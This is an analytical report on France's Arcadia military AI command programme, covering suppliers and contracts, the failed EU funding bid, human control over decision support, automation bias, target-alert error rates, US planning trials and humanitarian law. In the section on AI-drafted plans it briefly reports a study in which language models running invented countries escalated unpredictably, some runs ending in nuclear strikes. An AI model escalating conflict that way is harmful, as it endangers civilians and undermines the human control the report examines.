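Besides price, the risk of a gap in capability can discourage a customer from changing suppliers. When the domestic intelligence service kept Palantir after choosing a French replacement, the prime minister's office told AFP that it wanted to avoid "a capacity gap", according to Modern Ghana's *French spies break with data-analysis giant Palantir*. A corps at war would find such a gap even harder to accept, and would probably keep bad software until the fighting stopped.

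### What the contracts would have to contain

Justel described an aim. The contracts will decide whether a company has to respect it, and their terms are not public.

The state would first need to own the interfaces. A supplier that owned them could publish every version and still break its competitors' products by changing the interfaces every few months, with only its own products ready for each change. The contract should therefore give the state the specifications, the right to share them with anyone and the final say on changes. Newcomers also need somewhere to test their products, such as a copy of the system with invented data, since a start-up is unlikely to get access to a real data hub. The DGA's planned development kit for Artemis.IA had a similar purpose.

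Data rights are hard to define because they involve more than the drone video, which the army will obviously keep. When an officer notices that two marks on the map are the same tank and merges them, the correction is also data, and it is valuable to anyone training a model. If the supplier keeps the corrections, or the model it improved with them, the army can change suppliers and keep all its video but lose the improvements that came from its officers' work. A good contract clause would cover labels, corrections, trained models and the ontology that defines what the data means. It would also specify whether the supplier may use any of this for other customers. If suppliers may not, they will probably charge more, and some companies may not bid.

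An integrator fits the parts together, tests them and works out whose product is at fault when the system fails. If it also sells most of the parts, it has to judge its competitors and sees their technical details. In 2006 the US Congress barred companies that integrate major weapons programmes from having a direct financial interest in the parts, with some exceptions. Maven's early exercises followed another model, in which the contractor ECS Federal picked the other firms.

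France could also give the job to AMIAD or the CND, neither of which has a product to sell, but staffing would be difficult. The 300 people AMIAD aims to have must handle AI for the whole ministry, and integrating a command system could easily occupy a large share of them for years.

### Who has signed and who is bidding

Boursorama describes Arcadia as a digital "ecosystem" that France wants to create, which implies several suppliers. Seven companies come up regularly, but their positions differ widely.

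| Company | What it offers | Known agreements | Position on Arcadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Language models | Three-year framework agreement with the armed forces ministry, notified in December 2025 | Working on it, according to Justel |
| Airbus | Data analysis | Framework agreement worth up to €50 million | Working on it, according to Justel |
| Safran.AI | Software that finds objects in satellite images | None known for Arcadia | Working on it, according to Justel |
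| Thales | HexaForce, a command system | Artemis.IA, through the joint venture Athea | Working on it, and plans to bid on every layer |
| ChapsVision | ArgonOS, a data platform | Replacement of Palantir at the domestic intelligence service | Rival to Thales |
| Systematic (Denmark) | SitaWare, a command system | Reported French purchase of SitaWare in 2025 | Rival to Thales |
| Comand AI | Prevail, planning software | None known for Arcadia | No bid known |

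As far as is publicly known, none of these agreements is specifically for Arcadia. The Mistral and Airbus deals are framework agreements, which set the terms for future orders. "Notified" means that Mistral's has taken effect, not how much the ministry has ordered. The €50 million for Airbus is a maximum, so orders may total less.

Thales has publicised its system the most. It unveiled HexaForce in mid-September 2026, and Boero (2026), in *Thales lance HexaForce, remarquable système d'IA militaire*, describes it as an already tested, AI-assisted command system designed for NATO and its allies. HexaForce is very probably the contender that Thales built in five months. That is too short a time to write a complete command system from scratch, so it presumably consists largely of older Thales products with new connections and AI functions. This would not count against it, since Arcadia itself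 builds on Artemis. But the September launch is little evidence of how well HexaForce would work in a French command post, and in October Thales was still competing for the work.

According to La Lettre, its rivals include ChapsVision and Systematic, and the armed forces are keen to open the programme up.

ChapsVision became famous by winning a contract with the intelligence services for a project named OTDH (Baba Aissa, *Validée sur le papier, pas encore sur le terrain*, 2026). The company was founded in 2019 and has grown by buying 29 others, from which it assembled its core software, according to The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026). A Bloomberg analyst quoted there puts the intelligence contract at $100 million or more, which is a lot for a company with 2025 revenue of €200 million, about a twentieth of Palantir's. An army corps under fire has different needs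 from investigators searching through files, so success with the intelligence services would only partly prepare ChapsVision to supply the army.

Comand AI is much smaller. Opexnews reports that Loïc Mougeolle, formerly of the shipbuilder Naval Group, and Antoine Chassang, formerly of Snapchat, founded it in 2023 and had raised €11.5 million by the end of 2024. The company promises that Prevail will make military decisions four times faster and draft operational plans within minutes, taking account of the doctrines of friendly and enemy armies. These are a seller's claims, but planning help is the kind of function that a small firm could supply to an open system, even though it could not supply the whole system.

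The Danish firm Systematic is the most interesting test of what France means by "open". Its software already runs in NATO's land headquarters, so it has experience that newer firms lack. If the army rejected it only because it is Danish, "any manufacturer" would in practice mean any French manufacturer. If the army chose it for an important layer, France would have to show that it could keep that layer running without Denmark's consent, or accept a less strict idea of sovereignty.

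### A programme worth billions

La Lettre puts the programme's cost at several billion euros. Software alone would be unlikely to cost that much, so the figure probably includes equipment, such as the data hubs, and years of support.

"Billions" means at least €2 billion, which would equal everything France set aside in 2024 for defence AI up to 2030. Spread over ten years, that would be €200 million a year, as much as ChapsVision's revenue for 2025. La Lettre's *Les entreprises du Cercle de l'arbalète se positionnent sur les marchés* (2026) puts the CND's purchases at €1.3 billion a year, so Arcadia's yearly cost would be equivalent to about 15% of them. One contract of that size could turn a medium-sized supplier into a large one, or leave it dangerously dependent on a single customer.

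Companies are manoeuvring for contracts partly because the market is large. The Cercle de l'arbalète, an association of companies that supply the French special forces, set up a group in January to help start-ups and large firms gain access to the CND's contracts. Smaller companies often lack the lawyers and security clearances that defence tenders require, so the group may help them as much as a published interface does.

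Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, told the Senate in June that her ministry fully backed Arcadia, TNW reports. Foreign sales would help pay for the programme, and there may be demand. *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that European defence ministries wanted to rely less on American technology, and on Palantir in particular. Poland's defence ministry was evaluating European suppliers in June, The Star reported, but Poland has since chosen Palantir.

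### The application to Brussels

France also sought support from the European Union. The European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) is a €1.5 billion fund whose rules the EU adopted in December 2025. It can support European Defence Projects of Common Interest, which are large industrial projects that several countries run together. In March the European Commission (2026) set aside €325 million for them.

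By the deadline of 29 May, governments had submitted nine proposals. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026), dated 3 July, recommended five of them:

| Project | Subject | Countries taking part |
|---|---|---|
| DECODER | Drones and defence against drones | 26 EU members, plus others |
| IMSD | Maritime and seabed defence | 17 |
| SPACE | Military use of space | 16 |
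| EU-FIAMD | Air and missile defence | 16 |
| Eastern Flank Watch | Defence of the EU's eastern border | 15 |

The Council, which represents the member governments, approved all five on 28 September. The four that failed were Arcadia and projects for robotic ground units, artillery and a shared data space for defence AI.

La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that Arcadia was "deemed too typically French" for the time being, whereas the successful projects involved about ten manufacturers from several countries. The official text partly supports this, since the Commission wanted more ambition to bring together "the diversity of relevant industrial players and solutions". According to TNW, internal German notes more bluntly described the technology as exclusively French.

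But the Commission also found that the objectives weren't clear enough and the proposals weren't mature enough. It gave a single explanation for all four failures, so outsiders can't tell how much each fault counted against Arcadia. The Commission was assessing a plan for European cooperation, which could be immature even if a French prototype worked well in exercises.

The refusal cost France very little money. TNW reports, from the German notes, that Brussels had initially earmarked €3.3 million for the project, less than 0.2% of the €2 billion programme, and that France tried in vain to keep it. The winners' €325 million is also less than 0.2% of the roughly €190 billion that Nordic Defence Sector (2026) reports they hope to raise by 2036. Großwald's *Council Identifies the First Five European Defence Projects of Common Interest* (2026) makes a similar comparison, with budgets of up to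 €80 billion for a single project.

The status is worth more than the grant. It gives a project a recognised group of partner countries and, according to The Brussels Times' *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security* (2026), could lead to money from the planned European Competitiveness Fund. Partner countries would give Arcadia more users to share the fixed costs.

France can apply again when the Commission opens a new call for proposals, for which it gave no date. The Commission saw "solid potential" in the four failed projects and said that they might receive EDIP money for further development in the meantime. It is unclear from the German notes whether the lost €3.3 million was money of this kind. The first round took a little over seven months, from the call in February to the Council's approval. If another opened in February 2027 and took as long, a successful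 Arcadia would get its new status in September 2027, a few months before the earliest date it could enter service.

A better application would need companies from other countries. The July agreement with Germany on a shared digital backbone, reached two weeks after the Commission's refusal, could bring in German firms, and Systematic could add a third country. But France would then have to let foreign firms supply important parts, because a token partner would hardly answer the Commission's objection. The EU grant is far too small to justify redesigning the system, but the prospect of allied customers might justify it.

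### One large supplier or many small ones

Thales plans to bid on every layer, but that alone does not make Arcadia less open. The system is divided into layers so that the army can compare bids for each one and choose different suppliers.

If Thales won all of them, however, the interfaces could remain open on paper without any outside product using them. Engineers facing a deadline would take shortcuts between two Thales programs, and no competitor would be there to complain. A few years later, a newcomer with the full documentation might find that its product did not work with the system. Thales also starts with an advantage because it co-owns the company behind Artemis.IA and makes the army's new Contact radios. The government's decision to treat defence AI as an essential security interest could add to that advantage, because officials who buy quickly and without a full competition may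 turn to a firm they know.

There are still good arguments for a single supplier. The army would know whom to call when something broke, and it would not have to pay anyone to make ten companies' products work together. HexaForce suggests that a firm can move quickly when it owns most of the parts, which matters for a system due in about a year.

Dividing the work among many small firms can slow software updates. If ten companies each update their software four times a year, and a team needs a week to check each update for security flaws and compatibility, the checking takes 40 weeks. The army could combine the updates into four joint releases, but a company that missed one would have to wait three months to correct an error in its software, while an enemy in wartime may change its camouflage within days.

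Small suppliers also close or get bought. If each of eight firms has a 5% chance every year of closing or selling itself to a foreign buyer, the chance that at least one does so within five years is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. Those figures are invented, but French defence AI has already consolidated a lot. Safran.AI was an independent start-up named Preligens until Safran bought it in 2024, and ChapsVision has absorbed 29 companies. The state can protect itself by having each supplier deposit its code with a third party, which releases it if the firm fails or is sold, though the army would still need engineers able to take over that code.

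In *L'Europe face au tournant de la DefTech*, Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) argue that Europe should combine the robustness of its large defence groups with the agility of young companies, under explicit rules governing the two. For Arcadia, this might mean choosing one large firm to supply the computers, storage and security, which change slowly, and holding regular competitions for the AI tools that run on them, which change fast. That division seems sensible, but all the tools would depend on the large firm, so the state would have to own the interfaces between them and the firm's systems from the first contract.

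The army could test how open the system is before committing to it for years. It could remove one working part from the prototype, such as the image-recognition software, and give a competitor the documentation and a fixed period to replace it. If the new part worked within a few weeks, Justel's promise would be largely true. If the competitor kept needing the original supplier's help, the army would find out while it could still change the contracts.

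## Decision support and human control

General Justel says that the output of Arcadia's AI tools will only be advice. UNDEF reports that Berthier helps draft courses of action and that commanders still make the decisions. But by the time a commander decides, software may already have selected the reports the staff read, the plans they compare and the targets they check.

### Advice and autonomous weapons

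Decision support is software that works out answers for someone else to act on. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses a definition in which the software can suggest solutions that "can either be accepted or rejected by a human expert". A car's navigation system is decision support because the driver can ignore it, and so is a program that drafts three plans for a river crossing.

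An autonomous weapon needs no such acceptance. Governments have not agreed on an exact definition, but the Pentagon and the Red Cross use similar ones, in which the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Systèmes d'armes autonomes*, on the French government's information site Vie publique, quotes a narrower definition from a parliamentary report. Under that definition, an autonomous weapon can determine its own actions, and may even set its own mission or depart from the original intention, whereas an automated weapon carries out actions that an operator programmed in advance.

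A drone might fly to a ten-kilometre square, search for tanks and attack the first one it finds. This drone is autonomous under the broad definition but arguably only automated under the narrow one, because a person chose the area and the kind of target. A government that prefers the narrow definition can therefore reject autonomous weapons and still buy the drone.

Arcadia is a command system with no warhead, and France has announced no plan to let it fire by itself. Still, the margin between decision support and an autonomous weapon is small. *Comprendre les défaillances de la chaîne d'élimination automatisée* (Guillaud, 2026) presents a study by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, two critics of military AI, that divides an attack into six steps, from the sensors to the assessment afterwards. Numerama's *Robots tueurs autonomes* (2026) reports that autonomy already exists from observation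 through to the strike. If software did everything up to the selection of a target and could send a fire order straight to an artillery battery, it would count as decision support only because an officer still had to click.

The law offers little help in distinguishing decision support from autonomy. In a Le Monde interview republished by Amnesty International (2026), a researcher at the University of Namur said it was difficult to call the AI systems now on the battlefield autonomous without an agreed legal definition.

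### What a commander needs in order to decide

Clicking "approve" is a decision only if the officer has enough time to consider the case, enough understanding to judge the system's advice, at least one real alternative and the power to refuse.

Krim (2026), in *Terminator sous LSD*, recalls that on 26 September 1983 a satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more, to the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov. Petrov had very little time to decide whether to pass the alert to his superiors, as procedure required. They would then have had minutes to choose whether to retaliate. He did not pass on the alert, which turned out to be false. Petrov later said that a real attack would probably not have begun with so few missiles. He knew enough about nuclear war to doubt the warning, and he was willing to break procedure.

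Operators can also err by rejecting a system's correct output. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject its advice without good reason. Automation bias can make people act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. An army that trains its officers only to distrust software will make more errors like the one on the Vincennes.

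### A summary that leaves something out

If 400 reports reach a French corps overnight and Berthier condenses them into one page, the summary might omit an engineer patrol's report of a crack in a bridge. Even a commander who has time to read the page, understands every word and is free to reject it would not know to ask about the bridge, because nothing on the page suggests there is one.

Even a good model can often omit something important. If 20 of the reports matter and the model has an independent 98% chance of including each one, about a third of its summaries would omit at least one of them (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%).

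French industry has paid more attention to invented statements than to omissions. GICAT, the association of French land-defence companies, warns in a report summarised in Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire* that generative AI "can hallucinate". If a summary invents a bridge, staff can catch the error by asking which report mentioned it, but to notice that a bridge has been left out, they have to reread the reports, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

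Human aides also leave things out of summaries, but an aide who read about a cracked bridge may remember it when the conversation turns to bridges. Arcadia could partly compensate by listing the reports a summary did not use, and an officer could read a random sample of them. Reading a tenth would catch only about a tenth of the omissions in any one summary, but over several weeks it would show how often the model leaves out something important.

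### A ranked list of plans

With a ranked list, the commander at least sees alternatives. The ranking still depends on weights that somebody has chosen. Here are two invented plans, each with marks out of ten:

| Plan | Speed | Protection of own troops | Score if speed counts for 60% | Score if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| South | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

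A small change in the weights can reverse the ranking. A programmer who sets them at 60 and 40 makes part of the commander's decision, probably without knowing it. The commander should therefore set the weights, or at least see them.

The system's plans may also be less different than they look. If three courses of action all assume that the enemy's reserve will stay where it is, they could all fail if it moves. Staff can guard against this by drafting their own plan before reading the system's, although doing so uses some of the time the system saves.

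### A target list approved in seconds

If the software proposes 40 targets ten minutes before the aircraft leave, the officer has 15 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a label and look at an image, but not to call the division that last saw the target. The officer may refuse any target but must first find a reason, which approval doesn't require.

A quick final approval can be sound if analysts have already spent hours on the target, so the time spent on the whole review matters more than the time spent on the approval itself. Even a long review can miss an error, as happened with the school in Minab.

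The argument about Lavender, an Israeli program that searches databases for suspected fighters in Gaza, was also mainly about early reports that officers had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were prepared to accept. If so, people exercised control by setting a threshold for thousands of cases at once. Anyone who sets such a threshold needs to know what share of the alerts above it will be wrong.

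### Why most alerts can be false

Software with low error rates can still give an officer mostly false alerts. For example, it might search 10,000 objects, such as vehicles and buildings, of which 100 are real targets. If it finds 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 objects, it raises 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of the 585 alerts are correct.

Let p be the share of objects that are real targets, s the share of real targets that the software finds, and f the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are correct is then ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When real targets are rare, even a small f can produce more false alerts than true ones. Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy.

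| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 targets among 10,000 objects | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| The same, with only 1% of other objects flagged | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| The first case, after a second, independent check of equal quality | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| 500 targets among 1,000 objects | 450 | 25 | 95% |

The first and last rows describe the same software. It is right 95% of the time when used on an armoured column in open country, but only 15% of the time when used to search a whole region. Officers who learned to trust it on the column could easily trust it too much in a town. This calculation requires s and f separately, so a buyer cannot do it with a single accuracy figure like those published for Maven in 2024.

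A second check helps a great deal only if it is independent. A radar may well see through camouflage netting that fools a camera, but a second program trained on the same pictures as the first would probably make many of the same mistakes.

A human reviewer is one such check, but an imperfect one. If an officer accepts 95% of the true alerts and rejects 80% of the false ones, about 86 real targets and 99 wrong ones get through, so more than half of the approved targets are wrong. At 72 seconds per alert, the pace that US Army leaders wanted from a team of 20, one officer would need almost 12 hours to review all 585.

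### How people respond to a machine's advice

Experiments are needed to find out how many false alerts officers reject. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university. The public sample came from nine countries, including France.

Each participant saw a partly obscured picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds, depending on the round, to judge from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after answering. The researchers attributed it to either an AI system or a human analyst, which they described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

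The cadets changed their answers about 40% less often than the public. (The paper gives two sets of rates, 14% against 23% and 6.5% against 11.6%, and both show a gap of about this size.) Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when they believed the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6% when they believed it was still in testing. For the public, the two rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, the public followed wrong AI advice 9% of the time.

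The researchers think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill is another possible explanation, because people who know the answer have less reason to change it. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, barely better than chance. Skill is a weaker explanation for why the cadets responded to the test record and the public did not.

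The result is mildly encouraging for a French staff, because it suggests that officers can learn to ask how well a tool has been tested, provided the army tells them. But these cadets were in their early twenties, with no lives at stake and one right answer per picture. They also gave their own answers before they saw the advice. A staff officer who opens Berthier's draft first has no answer of their own to defend, so automation bias could be considerably stronger.

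Better software may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and officers catch half of its errors, errors get through 5% of the time. If a better version is wrong only 2% of the time, but officers relax and catch only a tenth of its errors, errors get through 1.8% of the time. The army should still want the better version, but the errors that get through would fall by 64%, while the tool's own errors would fall by 80%.

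EGE's *Robotisation du champ de bataille*, a report by master's students at a Paris business school, recommends attaching a confidence score to each suggestion. The scores would have to match actual accuracy, so that about four in five suggestions marked 80% turn out right, and they would need rechecking whenever the terrain or the enemy changed. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs make users verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

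### Plans drafted by AI

The best-known trials of AI in military planning come from the US Air Force. Its DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) gives software teams about two weeks to build a planning tool and then compares the results with those of human crews. The first round, in spring 2025, made planning seven times faster without more mistakes, the Air Force said. The next two produced more detailed numbers:

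| | Task | Human crews | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Solve problems involving air, sea, space and electronic warfare | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool |

Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said some of the plans in DASH 2 would have failed and described the errors as subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software had chosen for a cloudy day. The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, rates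 the software about as accurate as humans. These accounts are compatible, since the human crews also made mistakes. A single correction to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

Checking for subtle errors reduces the time saved. If an experienced officer needs two minutes to check each plan for a mistake like the infrared one, ten plans take 20 minutes, which is longer than the human crew needed to write three. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Nobody can check 300 plans in a battle, so the software would have to pick out the best few, and the commander would again get a ranked list.

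Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, written for the Air Force, reports that the software beat the human crews on quality as well as speed in DASH 3. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and put the crews under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews and the software received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the crews forgot some of the material while the software retained it. The company behind the best tool had prepared all of that data for it by hand. Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of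 action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out.

The comparison also pits the best machine against typical human plans. The simulation did not fully include the weather, which people added by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% is therefore poor evidence that the tools had overcome the infrared problem of two months earlier.

A French corps staff has experienced officers who plan in their own fields, often over days, so the AI's lead would probably be much smaller there. But a staff of 50 in six armoured vehicles, with too much to read and an enemy hunting for it, would have a lot in common with the crews in Las Vegas. The trials support using Berthier for first drafts. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, which fits the numbers better than the idea that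 AI outplans people.

The Air Force has continued the trials in 2026. Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that a follow-up named MASH brought faster decisions and better teamwork between people and software. Henley (2026) gives a similar account of another two-week DASH in September.

According to the GICAT report, in an exercise in October 2023, ten operators using ANTICIPE, an assistant from the French company Thales, rivalled the roughly one thousand operators at NATO's Brunssum headquarters. Thales helped to write the report, and the comparison can only hold for some of the headquarters' tasks, since ten people could not take over all its work. The report also gives the aim of cutting the decision cycle from 24 hours to a few minutes, which would leave a commander only those minutes to think about a plan.

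In early 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented countries in wargames with no human players. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are long out of date, and they were playing heads of state, so the result is weak evidence of how Berthier would plan a river crossing. The method would still be useful for testing Berthier. The army could give it the same situation many times in slightly different words and see whether it keeps recommending the same plan.

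### The law that applies to a staff

A report on Vie publique states as a principle that humanitarian law governs French operations and weapons in armed conflict, and that even self-defence excuses no breach of it. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977 that France joined in 2001:

- Distinction: a force may attack only combatants and military objectives. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, or whether a school or a house serves the enemy, the staff must presume that it is civilian.
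- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precaution: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose means and methods that keep harm to civilians low.

These rules apply whatever tools a staff uses, though none of them mentions software. An alert with a 15% chance of being right leaves a great deal of doubt, so the staff would have to find out more before treating the object as a target. The law sets no percentage at which the doubt ends. A program can estimate how many people are in a building, but whether their deaths would be excessive is a judgment that no accuracy test can settle. The duty of precaution also covers those who plan an attack, so staff officers who pass on Berthier's draft unchecked can't simply answer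 that the commander decided.

The same treaty requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. An image-recognition program that proposes targets arguably counts as a means of warfare, while an office database does not, and Berthier is somewhere in between. The review is also better suited to equipment that stays the same. Thales wants to retrain models during a deployment, and a new version may make different errors from the one the lawyers examined. To avoid repeating the legal work every few weeks, France could review the retraining process and set error limits that each version must meet.

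Another EGE report notes that a robot has no legal personality, so if something goes wrong, a court would have to look to the state, the soldier, the manufacturer or whoever certified the system. With decision support, the soldier is the easiest to identify because the system records who clicked.

The EU's AI Act exempts AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. It would not cover a version of Mistral's products made only for Arcadia, although it does cover the company's civilian products. GICAT still uses the Act's requirements, such as robustness and human control, as a standard for military AI, and thinks they are especially demanding in defence. The ministry could write these requirements into its contracts without waiting for a law.

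Nearly 60 countries, including France, had endorsed a non-binding political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It asks states to train personnel well enough to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

### French policy and its critics

France refuses to build fully autonomous lethal weapons. The defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, set out the distinction behind this policy in April 2021. It rejected weapons that could change their own operating rules, notably on engaging a target, without any assessment by the command, but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under strict conditions and human control.

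The distinction gives commanders a clear principle, but it excludes weapons that rewrite their own orders, which hardly any army would want. The drone that searches a square for tanks could be permitted. Because the opinion concerns weapons, the ban does not cover a target list that an officer approves in 15 seconds.

Compliance therefore depends on how the ministry builds and tests its tools, much of which is AMIAD's job. In October its deputy technical director, Alain Droniou, discussed with Thierry how the agency handles the tension between using AI in operations and guaranteeing respect for humanitarian law. Justel's assurance that commanders decide addresses one part of that tension, who is responsible, but leaves open whether they can do the job properly.

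Critics focus on that gap. The EGE students want human control that is "not purely formal", with someone able to contest or interrupt a recommendation. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) looks beyond the moment of approval to limits in a system's design and oversight throughout its life. The AI Now Institute and Airwars make a related point with their six steps, since an officer involved only at the strike inherits every error from the earlier steps.

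The army could test whether officers really control the software by planting errors in its output. Their rejection rate alone would not show this, because a rate of 1% could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking its advice. In an exercise, the organisers could add 20 false targets to a list of several hundred and count how many the staff approve, first with ten minutes per target and then with one. They could run the same test with a summary that leaves out an important report. The army could use the results to set a limit on how fast its staffs may work, and France could publish the method without revealing the scores.

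No new treaty is likely to impose such a limit soon. On 13 November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross published its president's appeal for states to act now so that machines do not decide the wars of tomorrow (CICR, 2026). A UN conference on autonomous weapons opened in Geneva three days later. *Qui décide de tuer quand une arme devient autonome ?* (Olivier, 2026) reports that the conference produced a new timetable for talks and that any agreement will have to wait until 2028. Arcadia could be in service by then, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might well not cover software that only advises. For now, the French army's orders will determine how long an officer has to look at a target.

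## What the trials show and when the system is due

Nobody can test an officer's control over Arcadia, or the system's ability to survive a broken link, until there is a working version. France has probably had one since autumn 2025, but does not expect to have Arcadia in service before the end of 2027. Both versions could count as "available", a word that can refer to three stages:

- A prototype in an exercise. Its developers are usually on hand, and the staff can go back to its old tools if it fails.
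- A version issued to one headquarters. It has clearance to hold secret data, and the staff there could take it to war without the developers.
- A system in service across the forces. Every command post that needs it has it, along with trained users, spare parts and regular updates.

The first and last stages can be years apart. The Maven Smart System took about three and a half years to get from its first trials in one American corps to a contract for thousands of users.

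### Trials in Romania, France and Poland

In June, General Justel said the army had tested Arcadia in two exercises and was about to test it in a third. The report of his briefing, reproduced in UNDEF's *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando en el campo*, includes no planning times, error counts or failure rates.

The first exercise was Dacian Fall, held in Romania in autumn 2025, in which the allies practised expanding the French-led NATO battlegroup at Cincu into a brigade of several thousand troops. Justel did not say which headquarters used Arcadia there, or for what. A brigade would have been an easier place to start than a corps because it has fewer command posts to connect. Cincu is also about 1,700 kilometres from Lille, so it would have been a good place to test how much a staff can do with servers in the field.

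Orion 26 was much larger. According to Janes, it was to run in three phases from February to April 2026. Ministère des Armées (2026) dates the phase called O4 to 7 to 30 April, so General Desmeulles made his claim on its fifth day. He commanded his own corps headquarters and five divisional headquarters, four of them allied. The 41st Signal Regiment supported the forward post, which took about 20 minutes to set up under cover, or two hours with better camouflage and a defensive perimeter. Desmeulles told Defense News that this was the first time NATO command networks had left fixed buildings for the field. French and NATO chains of command ran in parallel, to show where national sovereignty and alliance operations conflicted. Later in April, 12,500 French troops were due to take part in a live exercise that included river crossings.

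The exercise was a very good test for a command system, but the published times measure the command post's performance, not Arcadia's. The "very, very good" results that Desmeulles reported to Ruitenberg came from his corps's data-centred way of working. He described the new system as still to come, although Justel later said the army had tested it in the same exercise.

The most likely explanation is that a small team ran the prototype alongside the staff's normal tools, and the commander did not rely on it. The army may also have tested it later in April, after the reporters had left. Either way, Orion 26 is poor evidence that a commander can run a corps with Arcadia.

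The third trial was to take place at CWIX, NATO's annual interoperability exercise, in Poland from 8 to 26 June. Justel announced it on 4 June and Euronews' *Manœuvres de l'Otan* (2026) covered it on 7 June, both before the exercise began, so neither gives results. At CWIX, engineers connect allied systems and check whether messages keep their meaning when they pass from one to another. A good result would show that Arcadia could exchange certain messages with certain allies, but not that it helped anyone plan faster.

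Maven would have been an obvious partner for such a test. Palantir said before the exercise that it "welcomes the opportunity to integrate with Arcadia, or any other national system." France could publish its CWIX scores without revealing much about its tactics, and the scores would persuade the allies more than another demonstration would.

### Which date belongs to which stage

Because the army had a prototype before April, Desmeulles can't have meant that the first one was a few months away. He was more likely thinking of a version that his own headquarters could work with. The dates then fit together roughly as follows:

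| Date of the statement | What France or the press said | Stage it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2026 | Could be ready within a few months | Version for one headquarters |
| 11 April 2026 | Could be available for exercises in September 2027 | More complete version for one headquarters |
| 4 June 2026 | Already tested in Romania and France | Prototype |
| 29 September 2026 | Presentation to the press | No new stage |
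| 18 October 2026 | In service at the end of 2027 at the earliest | Start of service across the forces |

On this reading, the dates refer to different stages and do not contradict each other, but the first looks optimistic. Lausson, who reported the September presentation, called Arcadia the armed forces' "future" command software. A week after the presentation, La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions from France's anti-Palantir* (2026) also described a future platform, for which Thales was still preparing its bids. On 21 October, a Boursorama headline described it as something France "wants to bring about". A corps headquarters could have had an early version by then, since the journalists were writing about the whole programme, but more probably the "few months" had turned into a longer wait.

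The size of the job may explain part of the delay. The general staff wants a platform for all the armed forces, and equipping naval and air headquarters takes longer than equipping one army corps. But Desmeulles was already speaking of the armed forces as a whole in April, so that ambition was not entirely new.

"At the earliest" also means the system could arrive after the end of 2027. When La Lettre described Thales's plans on 6 October 2026, just under 15 months remained. In that time France has to choose suppliers, make their products work together, obtain security clearance and train the staffs. NATO took about as long to go from buying Maven to declaring full technical capability, even though Maven was a finished product that the Americans had used for years. France could still meet the date because it has a prototype and earlier work to build on, but it has very little time to recover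 from a failed test or a disputed contract.

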